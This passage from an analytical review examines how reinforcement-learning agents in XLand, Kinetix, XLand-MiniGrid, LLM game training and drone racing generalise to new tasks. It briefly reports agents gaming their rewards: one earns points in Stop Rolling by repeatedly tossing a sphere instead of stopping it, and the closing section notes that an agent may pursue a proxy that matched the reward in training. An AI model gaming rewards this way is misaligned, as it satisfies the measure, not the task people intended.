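Participation rose by only four percentage points, while the score at the 10th percentile more than tripled. The second-generation agent already reached a rewarding state on most of the tasks where later agents did. Later generations mainly learned to reach that state more reliably and stay in it longer.

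The agent scored zero on six of the 42 probe tasks, which lowered its overall average. If that average weights all tasks equally, the agent scored fairly high on the other 36, with a mean of about 683 points.

The agent's lead over the older agents on the generated tasks was largest in games that involved many facts, offered few options, or required several facts to change before any reward was possible. It was also larger for goals about two objects, such as putting a sphere near a pyramid, than for goals about the player, such as holding a sphere.

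### The claim about tasks that people can solve

Stooke and colleagues report that the agent earned reward on every test task that a person could solve. This claim depends on their judgement that the remaining 5%, about 590 tasks, were impossible. One of these tasks has a physics fault, and the rest require another player to hold an object or stand on a particular floor.

The judgement that these tasks are impossible is convincing when the goal requires another player to hold an object, because nothing in the game lets one player make another pick something up. It is less certain when the goal requires another player to be on a particular floor. Players can push each other, and the tagging gadget sends a player back to its starting point, which might be on the right floor. Stooke and colleagues write only that such tasks "can" be impossible, and whether a particular task is impossible must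 depend on the world, the gadgets and the co-player. They also looked for impossible tasks only among those the agent had already failed, and they argued from the rules of the game. Having people attempt the same tasks would have provided stronger evidence.

Participation is a low standard, even if every excluded task was rightly excluded. In Stop Rolling, for example, where the agent may not hold the sphere, the fourth-generation agent repeatedly lifted and dropped it, earning points only while it was in the air. This counts as participation, although the agent had not found a way to stop the sphere. The fifth-generation agent threw the sphere up the slope and blocked it with its body, often trapping it against a wall for the rest of the episode. The 10th percentile score is better evidence of competence, since the agent reached at least 82% of the reference on about nine tasks in ten.

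The paper's abstract extends the claim to every "humanly solvable" evaluation level, but this cannot include the probe tasks. The agent earned no reward on six of them, including Make Follow Easy, which was possible because a fine-tuned copy of the agent later earned reward on it consistently.

### Capture the flag and hide and seek

Neither game occurred in training. In capture the flag, the best agents of the fourth and fifth generations both found the opponent's base and took the cube. The fourth-generation agent often failed to find its way home, or the opponent tagged it and sent it back to its starting point. The fifth-generation agent usually returned with the cube.

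The two agents also played hide and seek differently. As the hider, the fourth-generation agent moved somewhat randomly and changed direction abruptly. The later agent moved away from the seeker, often up a ramp and to the far side of a platform, so that the seeker had to go round. As the seeker, the fourth-generation agent stopped once it saw the hider and did not anticipate the hider's next move. The later agent kept following the hider and rarely lost sight of it.

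These descriptions come from watching the agents play, but Stooke and colleagues also tested hide and seek on a larger scale. They saved 13 copies of the fifth-generation agent, one every 10 billion training steps, and had every copy play itself and every other copy. Each of the 169 pairings played in 1,000 different worlds. Copies from later in training were generally better in both roles, although the agent had never trained on the game or against these copies, so the improvement must have come from practice on other games. These 169,000 episodes are much stronger evidence of generalisation than descriptions of a few good matches.

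An experiment on avoiding conflict is harder to interpret. The agent could earn reward by putting either a purple or a yellow sphere on an orange floor, while the other player wanted the yellow sphere on a grey floor. Copies of the agent from later in training chose the purple sphere more often, leaving the yellow one to the other player, although this did not necessarily earn the agent more reward. Stooke and colleagues see this as a growing tendency to avoid conflict, but an agent that had come to prefer purple spheres would have behaved the same way. Swapping the colours would distinguish between the two explanations.

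Stooke and colleagues also built a version of Chicken, a game in which dominating the other player earns more reward than cooperating, but only if the other player gives way. As training progressed, the agent cooperated more with copies of itself, but it was more inclined to dominate copies from very early in training. The researchers suggest this is because cooperation works only if both players are capable of it.

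### A ramp made from a slab

In another probe task, the agent must get near a purple pyramid on a raised floor that has no ramp. It had never seen such a world in training. In the episode that Stooke and colleagues describe, the agent first walks around the block and then starts throwing objects around. After about five seconds, a slab lands partly on the upper floor. The agent uses its freeze gadget to hold the slab in place, walks up it and reaches the pyramid.

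Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agent threw the objects either because it was looking for a ramp under them or because it had learned to disturb its surroundings whenever it did not know what to do. In the second case, the agent had no plan to build a ramp before the slab landed. Freezing the slab at the right moment is harder to attribute to luck. The network's prediction of future reward then rose sharply, which Stooke and colleagues interpret as a sign that the agent understood it had found a solution. But in training, the agent could usually reach a target when a slope led up to it, so the prediction could have risen for that reason alone.

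This is one episode, but DeepMind also published recordings of agents reaching the pyramid in several different ways. In its summary, DeepMind says the agents' behaviours often seem accidental but occur consistently. However, the agent never earned any reward on another probe task with a very similar description, in which it must use objects to reach a higher floor.

Two more of the paper's case studies rest on single episodes. In one, the agent is carrying a black pyramid towards an orange floor when it sees a yellow sphere. Putting the pyramid near the sphere would also satisfy its goal, and the agent changes course. The network's separate predictions for the two options change at the same moment, which supports the view that the agent is comparing them.

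In the other, the agent has to place a purple cube near both a black cube and a yellow cube while keeping those two apart. It rearranges the cubes for most of a minute, arrives at a correct layout and stops. Stooke and colleagues call this experimentation, but it could also be undirected shuffling by an agent that can recognise success.

A broader analysis supports the idea that the network recognises success. Stooke and colleagues recorded its internal activity at 180,000 moments from test episodes and grouped similar patterns. From the group alone, they could tell whether the agent was earning reward at that moment, with a balanced accuracy of at least 80%, where guessing would give 50%. Since the policy does not receive the reward, the network must infer this from its observations and the goal. They found no sign that the network also tracked every other fact in the goal, including those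 in options the agent was not pursuing.

### A goal changed in the middle of an episode

Stooke and colleagues switched the agent's goal during an episode. The agent scored almost exactly as well when it kept its memory as when they wiped its memory at the switch, so pursuing the first goal did not interfere with pursuing the second.

The network's design may explain this result. The part that holds the memory does not receive the goal, so a new goal can change the agent's actions immediately, with no instructions from the old goal left in memory.

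The comparison also shows no clear benefit from memory, although we might expect an agent that has explored for a minute to find the next object faster than one that has just lost its memory. The tasks may have been too easy to show this advantage, since each goal was a single fact and the co-player stood still. The result is good evidence that the agent can follow a new instruction, but not that it reuses what it learned while following the previous one.

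### Where the agent failed

The agent failed some probe tasks in which it had to build a way across a chasm to reach an object. It fell in and could not get out. This could not happen in training, and Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agent assumes it cannot get trapped.

This explanation fits the behaviour, because a policy that treats every drop as harmless would have worked throughout training. But the agent may also lack the skill to build a crossing. Adding a safe path around the chasm could help distinguish these explanations. An agent that lacked only the building skill should take the path, while one that treated drops as harmless might still fall in. The results suggest that both problems contribute. The agent earned some reward when the gap was small but none when it was wider, so the difficulty of crossing mattered. Trial and error is also much less useful here because the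 agent cannot try again after falling, whereas an agent facing a wall can keep throwing objects until one lands well.

The agent's failure on tasks that required several ramps looks more like missing skill than a false assumption. It sometimes built one ramp, but failed when it had to climb several floors this way. If throwing objects produced a usable ramp in half of all episodes, for example, two independent successes would occur in only a quarter. The agent would also need suitable objects within reach for the second ramp, which may require carrying them up the first. Throwing objects at random does not prepare the agent for that, and training never required it.

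In Make Follow, the agent could succeed by walking to the target floor and waiting for the co-player to follow, but it never earned a point on either the easy or the hard version. Stooke and colleagues conclude that it lacks theory of mind, the ability to work out what others want or believe. The agent cannot see the co-player's goal, so it would have to move around, observe how the co-player responds and use what it learns.

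The agent may also have learned that goals of this kind can't be achieved. Most test tasks that require another player to stand on a certain floor are impossible, and the generator probably proposed many similar tasks in training. The training filter rejects tasks on which the agent does no better than a random policy, so the agent probably had little successful practice with tasks of this kind. This could also explain its failure on Sheep Herder, in which it must make another player stand near certain objects.

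Why it failed on Find Cube With Teaser is less clear. In this task the agent can see a cube but cannot walk straight to it, and it never earned any reward. It did earn reward on a similar task in which the target was a floor. It can therefore handle at least some detours of this kind, and the cube task may have been harder for another reason.

### Kinetix: strong on small levels, weak on large ones

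The Kinetix developers trained separate agents on random levels of each size and tested them on handmade levels of the same size. *DeepPHY* (2025), a set of physical reasoning tests for models that process images and text, describes what each size demands. Small levels mostly require using a single control well, as in pushing or swinging. Medium levels require coordinating several motors or thrusters. Large levels include difficult classic problems, such as making a robot walk.

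On small levels, the agent soon did better than a random policy and eventually solved most of the handmade tasks at the first attempt. On medium levels, it solved some tasks but had a lower average. On large levels, it improved very slowly, and its solve rate sometimes fell during training. *Kinetix* suggests that large levels are harder and that the shortage of solvable random levels gives the agent less useful experience.

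On one medium level about controlling thrust, performance declined as training continued, even though the average across levels rose. The developers suspect that a bias in the selected training levels caused the decline. Some ability also transferred to smaller levels, since agents trained on medium or large levels solved a number of the small handmade ones.

In 2024 it was unclear whether the weak results on large levels showed a limit to generalisation or only a limit of the training. One agent kept improving when it trained for longer on large levels, which suggested that the training was the limit. *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues, 2026) provides much stronger evidence for this. In its experiments, agents with standard settings stopped improving in Kinetix before 10 billion steps.

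Their explanation concerns proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the learning algorithm used in both studies. PPO repeatedly collects a batch of experience and adjusts the policy to fit it, but each batch gives only a noisy estimate of what would improve the policy. If the adjustments are too large relative to the noise, the policy keeps moving around a good solution without settling on it. To test this, Beukman and colleagues took agents that had stopped improving on a robot locomotion task and limited how far each update could change the policy. The agents immediately began learning again.

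A larger batch reduces the noise. The 2024 agents collected experience from 2,048 simulations at once, or about 524,000 steps per batch. Beukman and colleagues used more than a million simulations at once, and their agent kept improving up to one trillion steps, far beyond previous results in Kinetix. The 2024 results therefore probably understate what agents can learn from random levels.

Further training can also make an agent forget what it learned earlier. In a single run, the Kinetix developers trained an agent on small levels, then medium ones, then small ones again. The return to small levels lowered its performance on medium levels. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (Seth, Shah and colleagues, 2026) has since examined how task variety affects this kind of continued learning, in Kinetix and elsewhere.

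### Steering unfamiliar bodies

Kinetix ran the steering test described earlier, in which an agent has to move a machine underneath a target it cannot reach, with an agent trained on medium levels. The machines were a car, a snake-like chain, a body with thrusters, and 2,000 randomly generated bodies of three shapes each.

Under a random policy, the machine's final position was unrelated to the target's. The trained agent steered the car and the thruster body very well and the snake slightly less well. With the random bodies, the final and target positions were still positively related, but more weakly. The agent had therefore learned something about moving machines in a chosen direction that applied to more than one design.

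The agent did worse with the random bodies even though they resemble the training machines more closely than a well-built car does. One likely reason is that some of them can hardly move. A motor may only spin a loose part, or push the body in one direction but not back. Even a perfect agent could not steer such a machine reliably, so the weaker result may be due as much to the bodies as to the agent. Comparing the agent's result with the best achievable for each body would show how much the agent could still improve.

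### Fine-tuning in XLand

Stooke and colleagues fine-tuned their agent separately on a number of the probe tasks, with 100 million steps for each. They used a simple setup, without the task filter or a population of agents. For comparison, they trained new agents from scratch on the same tasks for the same number of steps:

| | Average share of the 900-point ceiling |
|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 9% |
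| General agent, first attempt | 39% |
| General agent, fine-tuned | 77% |

These tasks were harder for the agent than the probe tasks as a whole, on which it averaged 65% of the ceiling. Fine-tuning raised its score on every one of them. Most of the agents trained from scratch never earned any reward.

The paper also reports an average improvement of 340%, which seems to conflict with a rise from 39% to 77%. The difference probably comes from how the average was calculated. For example, if one task improves from 10 to 100 points and another from 600 to 700, the individual gains are 900% and 17%, an average of 458%, but the total score rises by only 31%. The rise in the share of the ceiling is easier to interpret, because a few tasks with very low starting scores cannot dominate it.

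After 30 minutes of fine-tuning, the agent also solved Make Follow Easy, consistently leading the co-player to the target floor. This does not show that it had acquired a theory of mind, because the co-player in this task always follows, so the agent could learn to walk to the floor without working out what the co-player wanted. Testing it with co-players that sometimes follow and sometimes run away would help establish whether it can infer what they want. The result does show that the agent already had most of the abilities the task requires and needed only brief practice to combine them.

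The comparison with training from scratch counts only the training steps spent on each new task. The general agent had already trained for 200 billion steps, enough to train 2,000 new agents for 100 million steps each. General training is therefore most useful when there are many new tasks to learn, or when an agent trained from scratch would not succeed at all.

### Fine-tuning in Kinetix

Kinetix took an agent trained on medium levels and fine-tuned a separate copy on each large handmade level. On average, these copies learned faster than agents trained from scratch, though there were exceptions, such as the level with large obstacles described earlier. The original agent had trained on scenes with at most six polygons and two joints, while large levels can contain twelve polygons and six joints, so what it learned was also useful on levels larger than those it had trained on.

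Car-Ramp gives the clearest example of what fine-tuning can add. A car must jump a gap to reach its target, and it has to drive backwards first to get a long enough run-up. This is difficult to discover because the small reward for approaching the target becomes a penalty when the car moves away. At each step, this reward is

κ(*d*ₜ − *d*ₜ₊₁)

where *d*ₜ is the distance before the step, *d*ₜ₊₁ the distance after it, and κ a constant. If later rewards are not discounted, the total over an episode depends only on the first and last distances. Driving backwards therefore costs nothing overall if the car then reaches the target. But a beginner that reverses and never makes the jump ends with a lower reward than one that drives straight to the edge. Ordinary learning therefore favours driving to the edge, from which the car cannot make the jump.

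Agents trained from scratch on Car-Ramp did not reach the target once in a billion steps. A general agent trained on large random levels solved it in about 5% of its first attempts, and reliably after a little fine-tuning. The 5% matters because reinforcement learning can strengthen a successful behaviour only after it has occurred. At that rate, an agent has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

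The general agent in this experiment came from a single training run, so 5% is not a reliable estimate for general agents as a group. *Kinetix* stresses that fine-tuning succeeded where training from scratch failed on only two of the 74 handmade levels. The other was the hard version of the walker, which the general agent could not solve before fine-tuning, so occasional early successes cannot explain both results. On the walker, the agent may have benefited from partial skills, such as moving several joints together, that brought it closer to the target without completing the task.

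More recent work on commercial games also suggests that the benefit depends on the kind of task. Magne and colleagues fine-tuned their general gaming agent on recordings of a game it had not been trained on, and compared it with an identical network trained from scratch on the same recordings. Averaged across different amounts of data, the earlier training improved task completion by 10% in a roguelike, a game with generated dungeons, and by 25% in a 3D action role-playing game. These gains are relative, so a 25% gain could be a rise from 40% to 50% of tasks completed.

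In the role-playing game, with only 30 hours of recordings, the gain was 52% for combat, 25% for navigation, and 5% for tasks specific to that game. Earlier training helped most with skills that many games share, and the agent still had to learn the rest from the new game.

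## How agents improve over repeated attempts at a new task

In the tests described so far, an agent either had to succeed at its first attempt or received many millions of further training steps. DeepMind designed the Adaptive Agent for cases between these two. It attempts a new task several times over a few minutes and can improve between attempts while its network's weights stay fixed.

### Tasks that no policy can solve reliably at the first attempt

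In 3 Spheres Jumbled, one of the Adaptive Agent's probe tasks, the player needs an object that does not exist at the start. Only one of three spheres creates it when picked up. The player does not know which one, and has time to reach only one sphere in each ten-second trial. If each sphere is equally likely to be the right one, no policy can succeed in the first trial more than a third of the time.

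An agent that remembers its earlier choices is more likely to succeed in later trials. It succeeds in the second trial if its first choice was right (probability 1/3) or if that choice was wrong and it now picks the right one of the other two spheres (2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3), for a total of 2/3. By the third trial it has either found the right sphere or eliminated both wrong ones, so it always succeeds. An agent that forgets everything between trials has a 1/3 chance in every trial.

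*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* also includes four tasks that look identical at the start, with the same world, goal and number of hidden rules. In one, the player only has to bring together two objects of the same colour. In another, two of the three rules lead to dead ends. The player can tell these tasks apart only by acting, and a wrong action can make the task unsolvable until the next trial.

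### How a network learns to learn

Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent on many tasks so that it becomes better at learning new ones. Hoppmann and Scholz distinguish between knowledge common to all the tasks and knowledge about the current one, both of which the agent must learn. In a memory-based system, the weights store the common knowledge and change only during training, while the memory stores knowledge about the current task and changes at every step. They name RL² (2016) as the first landmark method of this type.

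The Adaptive Agent trained on episodes of one to six trials, all at the same task. Each trial lasted 10 to 40 seconds, or 75 to 300 time steps. At the end of a trial, the world returned to its starting state, except that the agent might face a different direction. The agent kept its memory until the episode ended. At every step, the network also received its previous action, the reward it had just earned, the time left and the number of trials left. The original XLand agent's policy did not receive the reward.

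Training adjusts the weights to increase the discounted reward over the whole episode, including rewards in later trials. Suppose the agent brings together two unfamiliar objects in the first trial and earns nothing, but discovers a rule that lets it earn 60 points in the second. Training credits those points partly to the experiment, which makes similar experiments more likely in other tasks. If the system wiped the agent's memory between trials, the discovery could not affect the second trial and the experiment would have no value. Nobody programs a search strategy into the agent. Training strengthens useful exploration and memory of the results because they lead to more reward.

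### From experiment to refinement in one task

In the task Wrong Pair Disappears, one hidden rule creates the black cube that the player needs and another destroys the ingredients. The world also has limited visibility and drops that the player cannot climb back up. With one or two trials, the Adaptive Agent tries different combinations of objects and finds either the solution or the dead end. The dead end is still useful because the next trial restores the objects and the agent can try something else.

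Once the agent has made the cube, it no longer needs to experiment. In later trials it collects the right objects more efficiently, which leaves more time to hold the cube and earn reward. Its score in the last of eight trials is close to that of a copy fine-tuned on the probe tasks.

The team calls the early behaviour hypothesis-driven exploration. The recorded paths fit this description, but they would also fit a simpler rule of repeating whatever earned reward and otherwise trying something different. Both strategies require memory of earlier trials, but a task in which one failure ruled out several untried combinations could distinguish them, because only an agent that reasoned about the rules would skip all of those combinations.

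### How widely the scores improved

The team reports that the agent's score improved with more trials on over 80% of the 1,000 single-player test tasks. The largest gain came between one trial and two, but scores kept rising up to 13 trials. Only the last trial counted towards the score, so the agent could not benefit just from having more chances to get lucky.

The figure of 80% seems to come from a chart that sorts the scores separately for each number of trials. Like XLand's percentiles, this chart does not track individual tasks, so the exact share of test tasks that improved could differ from 80%. For example, if ten tasks score 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and the worst one then rises to 1, every position in the sorted list goes up by 0.1 although only one task has improved. Such an extreme case is unlikely here, and separate results for the 30 probe tasks show improvement on most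 of them.

Although the agent had learned to use several trials, when given only one it scored as well as an agent trained only on single-trial episodes.

The agent's first-trial scores were also almost identical whether it had one trial or eight, although it received the number of trials as an input. This suggests that it does not give up early reward to explore more when it has later trials in which to benefit. For example, a safe option might earn 40 points in every trial, while looking for a better one earns nothing in the first trial and 100 points in each trial after that. The safe option is better if there is only one trial, but over eight trials it earns 320 points and searching earns 700. An agent that makes the same choice in both cases therefore scores lower than it could in one of them.

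*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* offers two explanations. Such trade-offs may be rare in XLand 2.0, in which case the agent's behaviour would already be the best available. Alternatively, training may have discouraged the agent from sacrificing early reward, because it counted rewards from all trials and discounted later ones. The tests count only the last trial, so they favour early exploration more than training did.

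A separate agent, trained on a mixture of single-player and cooperative tasks, improved across almost 90% of the two-player test set. On 216 tasks that a single player could solve, two copies of this agent scored much higher than one copy paired with a random policy. The team interprets this as division of labour. However, a random partner can also get in the way, for instance by knocking objects out of place, so a comparison with a partner that stands still would have been better evidence. Recordings of individual tasks do show the copies dividing the work, such as by passing objects over a wall between them.

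### Comparison with human players

Both the agent and the human players improved with more trials on the 30 single-player probe tasks. The agent's median score rose at least as steeply as the humans' did, especially over the first few trials. The claim that the agent adapts on a human timescale is based on this result and refers only to the time spent on a new task. Eight trials take at most five minutes and 20 seconds, but the agent's training took 100 billion steps, equal to about 420 years of play.

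After the team adjusted the scores for the lag that players had reported, players and agents still improved over a similar number of trials. This is evidence that they learn at a similar pace, but not that they reach a similar level of skill.

A few tasks could be solved by people or by the agent, but not by both. In Spacer Tool, the player must bring together two objects that disappear if the player lifts or touches them, so the player has to push them with a third object. People could do this but the agent could not. The team notes that tasks requiring such a tool are extremely rare in XLand.

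With all rules visible, the agent could solve Small Workstation but people could not. Eight objects stand on a tall plateau, the player has to trigger five rules, and a clumsy touch can knock an object off the edge. Since the players could read every rule, they probably struggled with handling the objects using a mouse and keyboard over a slow connection. Their failure is therefore weak evidence about how well people learn.

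### The kind and length of memory

The team compared three types of memory in networks of equal total size. A plain recurrent network keeps one summary of the past and rewrites it at every step, so something the agent saw three trials ago remains available only if it survives hundreds of later updates. A network with attention also stores earlier internal states and can look up the relevant ones directly. The third type was Transformer-XL, a network built mainly from attention layers.

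Transformer-XL performed best. The plain recurrent network failed to adapt, but adding attention brought it most of the way to the Transformer's performance. Shala, Biedenkapp and colleagues later reported a compatible result outside XLand. They trained Transformers to use past attempts in several collections of simulated control tasks, including robot manipulation, and reported significantly better generalisation to unseen tasks than earlier methods.

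In the Adaptive Agent, each attention layer attends to 300 stored steps. Those stored states contain information from earlier steps, so six layers can in theory reach back 6 × 300 = 1,800 steps. This is four minutes of play, or six trials of the maximum length. In tests with reaches from 600 to 4,200 steps, longer memory raised scores, most of all on harder tasks and with more trials.

Scores on five trials kept rising as the reach of the agent's memory grew from 1,800 to 4,200 steps, even though five trials last at most 1,500 steps. Looking up a stored step directly was apparently easier for the agent than using information passed on through several layers. Longer memory still helped when every version used the same amount of computation.

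### Larger networks and smaller teachers

The team trained seven networks with between 41 million and 533 million parameters in total, of which between 6 million and 265 million were in the Transformer. After the same number of training steps, larger networks scored higher. Their advantage grew with the number of trials, so size helped more with adapting than with the first attempt. The advantage was also larger at the 20th percentile than at the median.

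A larger network needs more computation per step, however. When total computation was equal, the best Transformer had about 57 million parameters, and larger ones did worse. The best one trained for 23 billion steps, compared with 97 billion for the smallest network and 5 billion for the largest. Every network was also learning to imitate a teacher during the first 4 billion steps, so the largest had few steps left to learn from reward alone.

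The team also suspects that its software ran large networks inefficiently during play. When it counted only the computation used to update the weights, larger networks were still better, but by a smaller margin. The results therefore support larger networks for an agent that can train long enough, but not for every computing budget.

Large networks also depended on the teacher. Without one, a Transformer with 265 million parameters performed poorly compared with one with 23 million. When both started by imitating a teacher of the smaller size, the larger network clearly outperformed the smaller one. The teacher helped the larger network through early training, and its own ability did not limit the student's.

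Learning from a teacher helped even when the teacher was no larger than the student. The team trained a 23-million-parameter agent for 25 billion steps, then used it to teach a new agent. With the teacher's steps counted towards the student's total, the student still did much better than the original agent did after the same number of steps. The team suspects that agents form poor internal representations early in training and that a student can avoid them. A third generation improved further, but by less.

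### When improvement stops

Agents trained on episodes of at most six trials kept improving up to 13 trials, but not beyond. To extend this range, the team trained agents on episodes of up to 24 trials and made their memory reach back four times as far. A recurrent network summarised the recent past at each step, and the Transformer stored only every fourth summary, so the longer memory needed no extra computation in the Transformer.

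Agents trained on more trials and given a longer memory kept improving in episodes of more than half an hour. The extra trials had the larger effect and helped even with the original memory. The longer memory did not help agents trained on only six trials, presumably because their training had not taught them to use it. Those agents had learned to adapt in a way that suited short episodes, and they eventually stopped improving in longer ones.

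### Demonstrations

A demonstration can replace some of the agent's own experiments. In one test, a fine-tuned copy of the agent controlled its body during the first trial while the agent received the observations as usual. The agent then played the remaining trials itself. Its median score was higher than without a demonstration, whatever the number of trials, but it never matched the demonstrator. The agent had not seen any such demonstrations in training.

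The results for individual tasks suggest that the agent could remember only short solutions. After a demonstration, it often triggered the right rule immediately if the solution needed one or two rules. If the solution needed three or more, it tended to remember some and go back to experimenting. Demonstrations also helped it follow short routes but not long ones, probably because the long ones did not fit into its memory. On Small Workstation, it knocked objects out of place and ended up in situations the demonstration had not covered.

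Human demonstrations gave similar results on the six tasks the team tried. In Object Permanence, the agent tended to head left to the black cube, even when its goal was the yellow cube on the right. After one demonstration, it went right and collected more reward than the person had. But demonstrations did not help with Spacer Tool, or with Transform to Transport, in which the player must turn a fragile object into something it can carry and then change it back. The team suggests that these tasks differ too much from the training tasks. Demonstrations seem to help the agent choose between things it can already do, but in these tests they did not teach it abilities it had not learned in training.

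### A trillion steps in XLand-MiniGrid

Nikulin and colleagues trained a simpler memory-based agent on their grid version of XLand 2.0. Each task took place on a 13-by-13 grid with four rooms. They tested the agent on 4,096 tasks, measuring its total reward over 25 trials. The rules and the goal were hidden, so the agent had to infer even its goal from when it earned reward.

Nikulin and colleagues' agent performed far from optimally, especially at the 20th percentile. They then trained it on the most varied collection for one trillion steps, ten times the Adaptive Agent's 100 billion, but its results were still well below the best possible. Training for that many steps would take between 11 and 12 days on a single graphics processor running a million steps per second.

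This shows that experience alone was not enough for this agent, not how hard the tasks would be for a better one. The agent's memory was a plain recurrent network, which had failed to adapt in DeepMind's comparison. Nikulin and colleagues left a Transformer version to future work.

They also tested generalisation more strictly than the Adaptive Agents Team had. They removed certain types of goal from training but kept the rules, then tested agents only on tasks with those goals. A large gap between training and test performance remained in every collection, even the simplest, in which the agent does not need to create any objects. The Adaptive Agent's test tasks, by contrast, mostly had goals that it could read and had met in training. An agent can therefore learn to discover unfamiliar combinations of rules and still fail to discover an unfamiliar kind of goal.

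More recent work also finds that performance on new tasks depends on how much they differ from the training tasks. *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests agents in Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks. More varied training environments helped, but entirely new environments remained difficult for every method tested. Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) write in *Vintix II* that an earlier approach, which trains a network on recordings of other agents' learning, had generalised only to a limited extent to unseen tasks when applied to several domains at once. They used a different method to train an agent on hundreds of tasks from varied domains, and report clear gains on held-out tasks.

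### Recognising a task or learning it

An agent may improve over several attempts because it works out how an unfamiliar task functions, or because it recognises a task it has memorised and retrieves the right behaviour. In *Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) separated these cases by varying the number of training tasks.

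Their tasks are abstract decision problems with 16 states and five actions. A program chooses at random where each action leads and what it earns, under constraints that make the most valuable states hard to reach by luck. The network reads a long record of play and learns to predict the best action at each step. Wang and colleagues made four training sets, each with 128,000 records, from 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 128,000 different tasks. They then measured how far the network's prediction loss fell as it read more of a record:

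| Training tasks | Largest fall in loss on unseen tasks | Steps to reach an 80% fall |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.9% | Never |
| 1,000 | 38.0% | Never |
| 10,000 | 84.4% | 3,900 |
| 128,000 | At least 84.8% | 5,100 |

The network trained on 100 tasks needed only 880 steps to reach an 80% fall on those tasks but hardly adapted to new ones, as one would expect if it had memorised the tasks and used the record to identify which one it faced. The network trained on 128,000 tasks needed about as long on familiar tasks as on new ones, which fits better with learning each task than with recognising it.

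A network that learns more generally may look worse over the first few attempts, particularly if the test tasks resemble the training tasks. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend measuring performance after a long period of adaptation. The Adaptive Agent's training pool contained 25 billion tasks, far too many to memorise, so it probably doesn't improve by recognising individual tasks. But a test of at most 13 trials could underestimate agents that learn more slowly and more broadly.

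An agent learning a new task still relies on knowledge from its training tasks. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) compares a meta-trained Transformer with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action. Both received the same recorded experience from grid worlds held out from training. The Transformer earned more reward and found shortcuts, so it did more than repeat a recorded route. It also did better from locations absent from the record, probably because it had learned in training which actions tend to work in such worlds. That advantage would presumably shrink in worlds with a different structure.

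### Language models with several attempts

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) applied the same training principle to language models in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*. They trained Qwen3, a family of models with downloadable weights, on five games, including Minesweeper, Wordle and Blackjack. The model had three attempts at each problem and could read the record of its earlier attempts in its context. The reward was the number of successful attempts.

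They tested the model on two games that were absent from this training. In Maze, it sees only the squares around it. In Mastermind, it has to find a hidden sequence from feedback on its guesses. For comparison, they trained another copy on the same five games but with only one attempt at each problem. The success rates at the third attempt, for models with 8 billion parameters, were:

| | Maze | Mastermind |
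|---|---|---|
| No further training | 22% | 27% |
| Trained with one attempt | 45% | 21% |
| Trained with three attempts | 55% | 59% |

The 2023 study reported only the first-trial score of its agent trained on single trials, so it did not show how much that agent would have improved over later trials. Lin and colleagues provide this comparison, and their results support the view that practice with several attempts teaches something that practice with single attempts does not. The difference is clearest in Mastermind, where the model trained on single attempts did worse than the untrained one. Mastermind was not entirely unfamiliar to either trained model, because both had practised Wordle, which also requires the player to find a hidden sequence from feedback.

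After failing their first attempt at Maze, models trained with three attempts visited an average of 4.69 new squares on their second. Models trained with one attempt visited 4.11, and untrained models visited 1.64. Single-attempt training was therefore enough for most of the increase in exploration. Multi-attempt training may have helped more by teaching the model to use what it had found than by increasing exploration, although these averages cover only the mazes that each model failed.

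Larger models improved most at the third attempt and only modestly at the first, where the success rate could drop for the largest model, which had 14 billion parameters. This agrees with the Adaptive Agent's results on network size. Lin and colleagues suggest that larger models may spend their early attempts gathering information. The Adaptive Agent did not appear to do this when it had more trials left. Lin and colleagues stopped at three attempts because the record of play had to fit within the model's context of about 32,000 tokens (the short pieces of text a language model processes).

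## Why an agent that succeeds in training can fail on new tasks

An agent with a high training score can have at least three faults that only show up on new tasks. It may have memorised a route instead of learning a skill. It may be unable to cope with uncertainty because it was never unsure in training. Or it may have learned to pursue something that coincided with the reward in training. More training tasks can fix memorisation if they require different actions. They reduce uncertainty but cannot always remove it, and they correct a wrong goal only if some of them require different behaviour from the right goal than from the wrong one.

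### A memorised route

Drone racing is an unusually clear case of memorisation. The drone must fly through a series of gates in order, at speeds that can exceed 80 kilometres per hour. In *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, Green, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained a separate policy for each of several tracks, then changed the tracks to see what the policies had learned. At every moment, a policy receives the drone's orientation and speed, its own previous action, and the positions of the next two gates.

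In one test, researchers added a gate to a figure-of-eight track, on the path the policy already flew, so the drone did not need to change course. It passed through the new gate, then became unstable and crashed. The extra gate had changed the positions the policy received, and the policy could apparently cope only with the sequence of positions from its own track. In another test, a policy trained on a track called BigS flew a track called Kidney. It turned right at the first gate, as BigS required, and crashed.

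The network's predictions of future reward support this explanation. They are high only in a single corridor of positions when the agent was trained on one track, but across a much broader region leading through the gate when it was trained on many.

Green and colleagues compared these specialists with two agents that had trained on varied tracks. One was trained with an earlier method, Environment as Policy, which keeps changing the track layout to adjust the difficulty. The other was their own generalist, which trains on many tracks at once and replaces a track when the agent stops improving on it. They also trained a version of the generalist that sees camera images.

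| Policy | Success on unseen tracks |
|---|---|
| Specialist, one track | 0.0% |
| Environment as Policy | 2.4% |
| Generalist with gate positions | 69.8% |
| Generalist with camera images | 60.8% |

On four tracks designed by people, the generalist's simulated lap times were between 9% and 37% longer than those of the specialists. It also completed all four tracks with a real drone.

Training on many tracks therefore prevented much of the memorisation, but the low score of Environment as Policy shows that varied tracks are not enough. The choice of tracks made a large difference. The generalist's generator places gates along a smooth curve so at least one flyable path exists. When Green and colleagues scattered the gates at random instead, a combined measure of success and speed fell by half. They have not yet established how the generalist performs with moving gates, new kinds of obstacle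 or very different families of track.

An agent can also fail when the test varies something that stayed fixed in training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Quadrotor Racing with Random Obstacles* (2026) describes a policy, trained on one track with randomly placed obstacles, that can avoid obstacles in new positions but fails on new track layouts. By contrast, *Strategizing at Speed* (2026) reports that a policy trained on only four very different tracks consistently beat a planning-based controller on unseen tracks and did slightly worse than policies specialised for those tracks.

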